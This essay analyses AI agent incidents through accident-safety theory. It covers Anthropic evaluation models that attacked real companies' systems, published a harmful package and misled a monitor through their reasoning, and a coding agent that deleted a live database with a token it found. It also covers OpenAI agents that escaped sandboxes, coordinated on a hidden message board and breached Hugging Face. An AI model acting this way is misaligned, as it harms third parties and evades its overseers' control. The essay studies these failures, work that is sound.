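When an agent reports a missing file to its user, the user often can't restore it. Someone else set up the server, wrote the task or chose the permissions, and may never hear about the fault. The safety researchers James Reason, David Woods and Richard Cook used the terms "sharp end" and "blunt end" in their studies of accidents. People at the sharp end, such as nurses, pilots and control-room operators, act directly on the hazardous process. People at the blunt end shape that work from a distance through rules, tools, budgets and incentives.

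The nurse with the wet wristband works at the sharp end. The blunt end of that job includes whoever bought wristbands that aren't waterproof and whoever decided how many nurses the shift needed. The same person can be at both ends. A technician who sets up the hospital's network is at the blunt end of the nurse's work but at the sharp end of their own, where they have to cope with deadlines and faulty equipment.

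### Latent conditions and second stories

Reason used the term latent conditions for faults that lie dormant in a system until an action or a local event exposes them. He compared them to germs that a person carries without getting sick. For example, a wristband whose print runs in water does no harm until the patient washes. Latent conditions often come from decisions at the blunt end that seemed sensible at the time, such as buying the cheaper wristbands.

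Local rationality is the principle that an action made sense to the person who took it, given their knowledge and goals at the time. An investigator who follows it tries to reconstruct how the situation looked before anyone knew the outcome. British Rail's shunters no longer seem reckless once the investigator learns about the short couplings. The principle helps explain an action but doesn't imply that the action was right.

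In a 1998 report on patient safety, Cook and Woods contrasted two kinds of accounts of an accident. The first names someone whose error caused the harm. It tends to appear quickly, because anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the action that led to it. The second describes the conditions and conflicting demands that person faced, and how the same way of working had succeeded on other days.

### Six runs that entered real systems

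Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a case worth examining at both the sharp end and the blunt end. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

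The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden string. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and neither knew about it. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the string.

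Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500, but many of the runs may never have combined an open connection with a target that the model could not reach or defeat. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a model is to go wrong when both conditions are present. The six runs involved three models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that also belonged to a real one. After failing to complete the exercise against the simulated target, the model found the real company's website and attacked it. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It obtained several hundred rows of data from a live database, and in one run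 it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

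The third model, an internal research prototype, was still working on its simulated target when the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, reached the internet and tested at length whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

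In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped. It was cautiously optimistic about this but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Its researchers then ran more controlled tests for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September. They cut off a record at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence, and let the model continue from there many times.

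| Model | Its stated view of the target | What it did in July's cases | What stopped or restrained it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access | A notice that it had no permission |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Continued until the session ran out of time | A plain statement that the system was real, or a fresh reminder of the task's limits |
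| Research prototype | Part of a simulated internet, and later a real company | Stopped by itself | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real, or a way to quit without penalty |

The replays made the prototype's good conduct look more like luck. When the researchers let it continue from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance of stopping at each step adds up over a long run. That depends on whether its successive decisions are independent, which Anthropic could not establish.

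The September assessment also added a fourth incident that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

### What each end contributed

Most of the conditions for these incidents were in place before the models took their first action. Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, failed to check it, and told the models that it did not exist. They had not said which systems were in scope, and they were not monitoring the runs in real time. The duplicate company name and the 24-hour limit were harmless until a model searched beyond its target. These are latent conditions in Reason's sense. Closing the connection alone would have prevented all the intrusions.

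Another condition was the lack of a good way to give up. Researchers replayed the prototype's run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment made it impossible, as long as it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This is stronger evidence than the single run in which the model stopped, and it fits the earlier finding that models fabricate less when they have an explicit way to declare failure.

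The fourth incident involved a cruder version of the same problem. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible, and tried to abort. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it searched elsewhere and entered the third party's system, where it read one person's private information.

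But none of these conditions forced a model to attack anyone. The open connection made the intrusions possible and the missing exit made them more likely, but the models still had a great deal of evidence that the systems were real. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during its run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems, while the model had clearly read only 1 percent that way during the run.

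That comparison probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, whereas the original model was working on a task and often didn't consider the question. The prototype's figures give a fairer comparison because they cover the period when it was testing whether the evidence was real. It read 31 percent of the evidence as real, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy given the same evidence.

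The models' own recent activity seems to have kept them going. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, the rate was 40 percent. Pilots sometimes press on with a landing in worsening weather after committing to it, which aviation researchers call plan continuation bias. The two behaviors look very similar from the outside, but a pilot may be influenced by fatigue or worry about stranded passengers, and the replays don't show what has a similar effect in a model.

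Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that its actions weren't permitted.

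In July, Anthropic in effect explained its models' behavior by local rationality. It had made a false statement to the models, so they were arguably reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise. This explains their first steps well, because designers of security exercises add realistic details on purpose, and a realistic-looking target is therefore little evidence that the target is real. The explanation is much weaker for what the models did after many hours of contrary evidence. Investigators of a human accident couldn't test it further, because they can't put a nurse back on the same shift with one fact changed. Anthropic could do almost exactly that with its models, and the results suggested that local rationality was an incomplete explanation.

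### A wrong picture of the world

Woods repeated Norbert Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines that act correctly for a world they are not in. Mythos 5's reasoning about the date fits this warning almost perfectly. The year was 2026, but because the model was trained on older material, the correct date looked to it like a sign that the environment was staged.

Training may also have encouraged the error because many training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards that conclusion when they are uncertain. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake. This happened in about 0.025 percent of episodes, mostly in computer tasks where faults in the environment blocked some of the intended solutions. The websites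 in those cases were fake, but acting on the same excuse is dangerous when a website is real.

Woods also describes a second possible mismatch, between the world and what people think the machine is doing in it. Both mismatches were present here. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular believed that the environment was closed, and Anthropic passed that false belief on to the models in its prompt. A model can also pass a false belief on to the system monitoring it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

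If a mistaken view of the situation fully explained the conduct, correcting that view should have corrected the conduct, and for the prototype it largely did. The prototype backed away in every replay when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in no replay when they replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one.

The correction worked much less well for Mythos 5. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the situation was real led it to write that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of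 replays.

Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that the company was real but misjudged what it was permitted to do, so a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. The model engaged with the real system in about 69 percent of replays without the record and 67 percent with it. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading rather than changing anything. A firmer note in the user's turn stopped the engagement completely.

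Wiener's warning therefore fits the prototype well. It fits Opus 4.7 if permission counts as part of the world, and Mythos 5 only in part. Better information alone may not correct a machine that notes that its surroundings look real and then writes "proceeding regardless".

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Anthropic's models were attacking things because that was their assignment, but the same division between the sharp end and the blunt end appears in ordinary work. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

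The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when a credential mismatch blocked it. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required a token, a string that works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. One request with that token deleted both the live volume and its backups, because Railway stored the backups inside the volume.

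PocketOS staff had created the token to manage web domains and stored it there. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that they would never have stored it if they had known it could also delete live data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained that the deletion request was properly authenticated, so Railway's system treated it like a request from any other program. Customers who deleted something through Railway's website had time to undo it. According to a summary on daily.dev, Railway extended that delay to deletions by programs only after the incident.

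The token resembles the spare barcode taped to a medication cart. Staff had left both within reach to make their work easier, and both could do more than they intended. But the nurse knew what the barcode was for and used it for a patient who needed the medicine, whereas nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It could have reported the mismatch and put its task on hold.

PocketOS was down for about 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. That headline is a first story. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor is another, because it attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision. Crane wanted a second story. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), he dismissed the "surface story" and blamed systemic failures at two vendors.

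Crane's version goes further than the headline, but he blamed two outside vendors. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to the live system, and PocketOS made that decision. Abdelwahab's account naturally begins with the fact that Railway's system had received a valid request. A second story can easily become another first story in which a vendor takes the blame instead of the operator. Railway recovered the data, but until then PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old, which the company can't blame on its agent.

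The written "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence than it looks. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This shows that it could match its actions to the rules afterwards, but not that it had considered the rules beforehand. Similarly, Opus 4.7 claimed authorisation in answer to one of Anthropic's questions and withdrew the claim in answer to the next. The commands the agent ran and the permissions attached to the token are a better basis for an explanation.

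### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", while noting that no sharp line separates the two. OpenAI classed its own July case as misaligned behaviour, though in an outlier scenario. The circumstances differed, as OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had used an open connection. Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that the models had not escaped. It also observed that both companies' models seemed intent on their assigned tests rather than on goals of their own.

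In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they had written. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment as well as to the misconfiguration. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic still found no sign of a separate goal, coordination between agents or any attempt to hide evidence.

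The revised judgement seems right. The open connection explains how the models could reach real organisations, and the replays are good evidence that they carried on because of something in the models themselves. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states provide weaker evidence. They suggested unspoken doubts about the simulation, but Anthropic's researchers regard those results as inconclusive.

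The choice between the two labels affects the remedy. If the failure was operational, the remedy is mainly containment, and many people drew that lesson in July. In *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Simmons (2026) reported security specialists' calls for better operational controls. The specialists were right about the controls, but sealing the test environment would not have changed how the same model behaved in another environment that someone had forgotten to seal.

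A critic could object that the systems view excuses whoever acted. Woods, Cook and Reason developed their ideas partly to protect nurses and operators from managers who found it convenient to blame them. An AI company is in a different position, because it makes the agent as well as much of the agent's workplace. If it blames an intrusion on a misconfigured network, it diverts attention from its product. It can also blame a rogue model, which diverts attention from the people who connected the network and chose how to train the model.

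Defenders of the systems view answer that explaining a harm and assigning accountability for it are separate tasks. The first is meant to find what to change so that the harm doesn't happen again, and the second to establish who must disclose it, repair it and answer for it. A hospital can compensate a patient while concluding that the nurse acted reasonably. Anthropic took a version of this position in July, when it promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is in keeping with the software industry's "blameless" reviews, in which companies punish no one so that staff will speak openly about what they did.

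The reply is sound, but it works less well when the party that may be accountable also writes the explanation. Anthropic held the records, ran the replays and decided in July which label fitted best. To its credit, it published evidence against its own first account and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to records and staff. The case for blamelessness is also weaker for the model than for the engineers. An engineer who fears dismissal may withhold what investigators need to know, but investigators can read a model's records whether or not anyone blames it.

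### Worker, tool or product

In a FreeBSD forum discussion of the PocketOS case, one commenter listed AI with hammers, chainsaws and staplers. Seeing the agent as a tool usefully leaves responsibility with people. But unlike those tools, the agent interpreted a fault, chose a remedy and found the means to carry it out. Those steps make up most of what happened, so an explanation of the case has to include them.

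It makes more sense to treat the agent as a sharp-end worker when describing how an incident unfolded. The agent acts directly on the process, encounters faults that the designers didn't foresee, and works with whatever others have left available to it. The questions that safety researchers ask about a nurse are also useful for an agent: what information did it have, what was it trying to achieve, and what would have happened if it had stopped?

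However, the blunt end also shapes an agent's tendencies, more than it shapes a nurse's. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks with a legitimate block, where only accepting failure earned reward. The second did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was some weak evidence that the blocked tasks made the model lazy.

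This was the kind of trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness that Hollnagel describes. It was locally rational because the benefit was obvious to everyone who used the model, while the evidence of risk was small and uncertain. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's conduct. In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model a broader set of such exercises. This copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment doesn't prove that the omission caused the July incident, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

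The choice of model version was also a latent condition, but one in the agent itself, and changing the model made a difference. In a simulation of the exercise where the only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so their rates in a real one could be lower. Perrow argued that replacing the operator leaves the dangerous combination in place, and this holds for the open connection, which would have been there for any model.

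Calling an incident a "model failure" doesn't move responsibility away from the blunt end. In the Anthropic case, one company had trained the models, written the prompt and commissioned the tests. Responsibility is harder to divide in the PocketOS case, because Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the harness, Railway had decided what a token could do, and PocketOS had left a token in a file.

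## Drift into failure: how exceptions become normal

A latent condition can come from one mistake, such as a misunderstanding about a network connection, but many develop over years. Staff make an exception, nothing goes wrong, and the exception becomes the starting point for the next one. Drift into failure is a slow movement towards an accident through small steps that each seem reasonable at the time. It could explain how agents' behaviour gets worse and why the people overseeing them allow it to.

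### How work moves towards a limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within three limits: the points where the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, and the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move it towards the safety limit.

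People also vary how they work from day to day, and so discover which methods save time or effort. Suppose a crew's safety check takes 30 minutes on average, give or take five, and pressure to finish shortens the average by three seconds a day. Nobody would notice such a small change amid the daily variation, but after 600 working days no time would be left for the check.

The safety limit is hard to see because hazardous systems usually have several safeguards, so skipping one has no visible effect. How much one person can safely skip also depends on what others have skipped. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, separate departments had made decisions about its cargo, passenger numbers, schedule and docking. Rasmussen argued that each was trying to save money and none could see how the decisions combined. Even if nobody had made a mistake that day, some other ordinary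 variation would probably have set off the accident later.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process at NASA, whose space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986. Rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, had shown damage on earlier flights. Engineers added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. At each review, engineers and managers compared new damage with what they had already accepted, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful missions had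 convinced them that it was safe to fly.

The organisational theorist Scott Snook studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. He used the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work but assumes the others still follow them, and the difference matters only when the units suddenly depend on each other.

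Dekker combined these ideas in *Why we need new accident models* and developed them further in the 2011 book *Drift into Failure*. Much of Dekker's argument rests on an imbalance in feedback. A company learns at once how much time or money a shortcut saved. It can't easily measure how much safety it gave up, and an uneventful day looks like proof that the shortcut was safe. The shortcut then becomes the baseline for the next one.

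### The jackscrew of Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft, an MD-80, adjusted the angle of its horizontal tail with a jackscrew, a long screw that turned inside a nut. The nut's thread had worn away, and no other part could do the thread's job.

Mechanics protected the nut by greasing the assembly to slow the wear and periodically measuring the play between nut and screw to check the wear. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the American accident investigators to the aviation regulator, traces how the airline changed the intervals for both tasks. The 1985 figure for greasing comes from Dekker.

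| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Change | Time between wear checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | 500 | −29% | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | 26 months |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (8 months) | +59% | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |

In 1988 the airline abolished one category of routine check and moved its tasks to other checks, with the jackscrew to be greased at every eighth "A check". In 1991 and 1994 it lengthened the time between A checks. Greasing stayed at every eighth one, so its interval grew without anyone having to decide anything about the jackscrew.

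In 1996 the airline could cite the manufacturer, which had recently raised its own recommendation to 3,600 hours, so the airline's 2,550 looked cautious. But the people who set the manufacturer's new figure had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change.

The wear check also became less frequent as part of a larger package. To justify the 1996 extension, the airline gave the regulator the maintenance histories of five aircraft, but it did not consider the wear check separately. The interval grew by 15 percent, from 26 to 30 months, but the number of flight hours between checks rose by about half because the airline was also flying its aircraft more.

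Long intervals looked safe because the manufacturer had expected slow wear, with the play reaching 0.0265 inches after 30,000 hours. At that rate, 9,550 hours would add less than 0.009 inches, under a quarter of the permitted maximum of 0.040 inches. The calculation holds only if mechanics grease the screw properly each time.

Longer intervals between greasings made the airline less able to tolerate a missed one. With a 500-hour interval, one missed greasing leaves the jackscrew without fresh grease for 1,000 hours, and with a 2,550-hour interval, for 5,100 hours. According to Dekker, the jackscrew recovered from the ocean may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. As long as mechanics never missed a greasing, the airline could not tell from its flights that it had lost this tolerance.

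In September 1997, mechanics measured the play in the accident aircraft at exactly 0.040 inches. A later measurement gave 0.033, and they returned the aircraft to service without replacing any parts. The next check was not due until March 2000. Under the manufacturer's recommended limit on flight hours, that check would have taken place at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

Nobody had to record these measurements, so the airline had no trend to examine. Mechanics also had little reason to report how hard the greasing was. The mechanic who last greased this jackscrew described working at night from the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain, wearing a headlamp. Dekker argues that such conditions never appear in incident reports because the people involved see them as a normal part of the job.

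### From a note to an intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also followed weeks of smaller events centred on an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages to agents in sandboxes. On 8 May, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through this service and incidentally left a file on it. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

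By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet without permission, partly by using information in the notes. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no action in response.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym security test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. However, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

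Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the service unavailable. While investigating the next day, staff discovered the takeover and shut the service down. On 5 and 6 July, they removed the shared login, blocked the vulnerable routes they knew of and brought a rebuilt version online. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to the breach. It told the public the following day.

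Outsiders know most of this sequence only from OpenAI. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the question of when OpenAI realised its models were responsible was still unanswered. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research focused on the period from 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation.

### Three places to look for drift

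Drift could have occurred within a single run, across training, or in how OpenAI's staff responded to warnings, and each would be a different kind of change.

| Where | What would move | What would push it | What feedback is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | The steps the agent is willing to take | An unfinished task and the agent's own earlier steps | Any signal that a working method is out of bounds |
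| Training | How often the model tries forbidden routes | Reward for finished tasks | Any sign in the reward of how the agent finished |
| Organisation | How serious a warning must be before staff stop a run | The cost of interrupting research | Any visible harm from letting a run continue |

OpenAI found that its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked within a single run. This could be drift, but there are simpler possible explanations. An agent may have a fixed chance of crossing a limit at each step. If that chance is one in a thousand, about 10 percent of agents will have crossed a limit after 100 steps and 63 percent after 1,000, even though none has become less careful. Or an agent may be willing to use forbidden methods from the start, but do so only after it runs out of permitted ones, which are easier.

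Drift requires the agent's standard to change. Researchers could test for this by stopping an agent late in a run and giving a fresh copy of the model the same task and facts, but no record of what the agent had done. If the copy refuses a step that the original takes, the earlier conduct probably influenced the original's decision. In Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, which come close to this test, a reminder of the task's limits worked much less often once three of the model's own turns had followed it. Drift within a run is therefore plausible, though it would happen over hours rather than the years it took at the airline.

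Reinforcement learning fits Rasmussen's model closely. An agent's attempts at a task vary during training, as a worker's methods do, and reward supplies the pressure. A successful crossing can go unnoticed, just as a failure to grease an aircraft's jackscrew can, because the aircraft usually still lands safely. OpenAI reviewed its training runs after the intrusion, when it was too late to correct them.

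Probing of the environment became more common during one of these runs, although the model's growing capability may have contributed. Vaughan was most interested in how NASA's engineers, having seen and discussed the damage, convinced themselves that it was acceptable. But training can make a forbidden action more common without anyone, including the model, judging it acceptable. The evidence from training therefore supports Rasmussen's account of pressure better than it supports normalisation of deviance.

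OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, let a run continue in June, and resumed testing in July after blocking only some of the routes. Stopping a test has an immediate downside, while letting this one continue seemed harmless until the service failed. By then, agents had controlled the service for more than a week. This resembles the imbalance in feedback that Dekker describes, although OpenAI's report does not say that anyone felt pressure to keep the tests running.

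However, the known responses became stronger over these weeks. Staff investigated in June, shut down the service in early July and blocked the whole evaluation on 20 July. If their standard had been slipping, similar warnings should have produced weaker responses. But the agents' conduct was becoming more serious, so the stronger responses could still reflect a looser standard.

There is also little sign that anyone knowingly accepted the risk. At NASA, engineers and managers reviewed the O-ring damage together. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May and responders had identified it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the board or its significance, so they could not have grown used to the warning. This looks more like Snook's separate units, or an ordinary failure to pass on information, than like Vaughan's NASA. OpenAI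 now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### Can an agent without memory drift?

Each step in drift builds on the last one. An agent that forgets everything when a run ends can't build on earlier runs, so a thousand runs could all go wrong in the same way without any drift between them. Drift between runs becomes possible if something carries the results of one run into the next.

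At OpenAI, exceptions became normal through shared files. The note of 12 May was only a request for a missing file. By 17 June agents were coordinating in two-way messages, and by 26 June they were exchanging methods for getting past restrictions. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working logins for Hugging Face accounts where others could use them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control.

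The growth of the message board is the clearest candidate for drift in the incident, because later agents built on what earlier ones had left. They did not need to remember an earlier run, just as a new nurse can learn shortcuts from senior colleagues without having invented them. But the dates are those of the earliest messages that OpenAI could confirm, so the real progression may have been less orderly.

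Training updates can also preserve what happened in earlier runs, and they are harder to remove than files. After OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, agents had a new message board within three days, this time writing their messages in folder names instead of files. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the earlier board and the unauthorised internet access existed, so the habit of using a board may have survived in the model after the notes were gone. But agents had invented a board in May without such a precedent, and they might have done so again. Running a copy of the model saved before May in the rebuilt environment would help show which explanation is right.

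### Objections to the theory

The drift account of Flight 261 is open to the criticism Dekker makes of accident investigators, that they rely on hindsight. Anyone who knows that an aircraft crashed can search its records for a trend that leads to the crash. The account starts with a greasing interval of 300 hours, a figure from the certification documents that never appeared in the manufacturer's maintenance plans. It also puts the interval at 1,000 hours in 1987, but the NTSB found that the airline was greasing every 500 hours that year, more often than before. The doubling in 1988 was also too large to be called a small step.

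Inspections after the crash found reportable problems in six of Alaska's 34 MD-80s, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). US Airways greased its jackscrews at the same interval of 2,500 hours and had none in 62 aircraft, so the long interval evidently wasn't enough to cause excessive wear.

A defender of the theory can answer that the interval mattered only when someone missed a greasing or did it badly, and US Airways may have done the work better. People could also have noticed a weakness in the extensions at the time. The NTSB concluded that Alaska Airlines lacked adequate technical data to show that a longer wear-check interval was safe. The airline had treated a lack of recorded problems as sufficient reason to extend it.

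The theory is also hard to refute. Dekker writes that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". A crash then confirms the theory, and a good safety record doesn't count against it, because the crash may simply not have happened yet. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of Rasmussen's model that reproduced drift in various scenarios. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift in principle, but not that they caused any particular accident.

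Some of Dekker's claims are easier to check. For example, he claims that in very safe systems, such as Western commercial aviation, accidents follow normal work rather than reported incidents. Two alerts, an outage and a known takeover preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. This doesn't refute his claim, because OpenAI's research environment was hardly a very safe system. But there is less need to explain the intrusion by invisible drift, because people had seen several of the warnings.

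Critics can also object that talk of drift hides deliberate choices. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the accident board found the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, had repeatedly let Alaska reduce its greasing and wear checks without good reason. Dekker writes that nobody violated any rules, but the airline allowed 9,550 hours between wear checks, more than the manufacturer's recommended maximum of about 7,000, because it applied only the limit in months.

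A rival explanation of the Challenger disaster is that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers' last-minute objections. According to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book, Vaughan found no broken rules and nobody who knowingly gambled with lives. Vaughan argues, in a quote in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, that blaming managers drew attention away from the view of the problem that engineers and managers had developed together over the years.

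Both explanations can be partly true. A gradual change in what seems normal may explain why a choice looked acceptable, but somebody still made the choice. On 27 June, someone at OpenAI advised that the run could continue. To judge that advice, an investigator would need to know what the person had been told, whether they had the authority to stop the run, and what consequences they would have faced for stopping it.

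### Telling drift from a single bad decision

A record shows drift if people treated similar cases more leniently over time and justified new exceptions by pointing to earlier ones. By contrast, a single bad decision leaves the standard unchanged, and most colleagues with the same information would have decided differently. Alaska Airlines' record only partly meets the test for drift. The airline lengthened its greasing interval four times in a row, but investigators couldn't establish what justification, if any, it had given for three of those increases, so it is unclear how far staff relied on earlier success.

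To find out whether OpenAI's standard for responding to alerts slipped, an investigator would need all the comparable alerts from the months before the intrusion, including those that came to nothing, with the response to each and the reasons given at the time. A few alerts now known to be important can't show how staff usually responded. Engineers who didn't know the outcome could also review the alerts in random order and say which should have stopped a run. If their threshold matched the one staff used in May but was stricter than the one used in July, the standard had probably slipped.

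Developers can get better evidence about a model by saving copies of it throughout training and running each copy many times on the same set of broken tasks. An increase in boundary crossings in later copies would suggest drift if it also appeared on tasks where the earliest copies already had the skill to cross the boundary.

Rasmussen thought the most promising approach to safety was to make the limits explicit and visible to the people working near them. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, and now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Staff may still make exceptions, but if they record each one, a reviewer can see whether exceptions are becoming more common before anything goes wrong.

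## Normal accidents: complexity and tight coupling

Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that normal accidents come from how a system's parts are connected. Unlike drift, they don't require a change in people's standards or habits. If agents work in environments prone to such accidents, better agents and more alert staff could make them rarer but could not rule them out.

### Interaction and coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow classifies systems by two properties. One is how their parts interact. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, people can follow how a failure affects later steps. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not see or understand at the time. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault can have effects far from where it began.

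The other property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly triggers the next, the steps cannot wait or change order, and there are few substitutes for anything that fails. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because people understand what happens when it breaks but cannot stop the water. A university is complex, but its coupling is loose because a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow considered such systems the most vulnerable.

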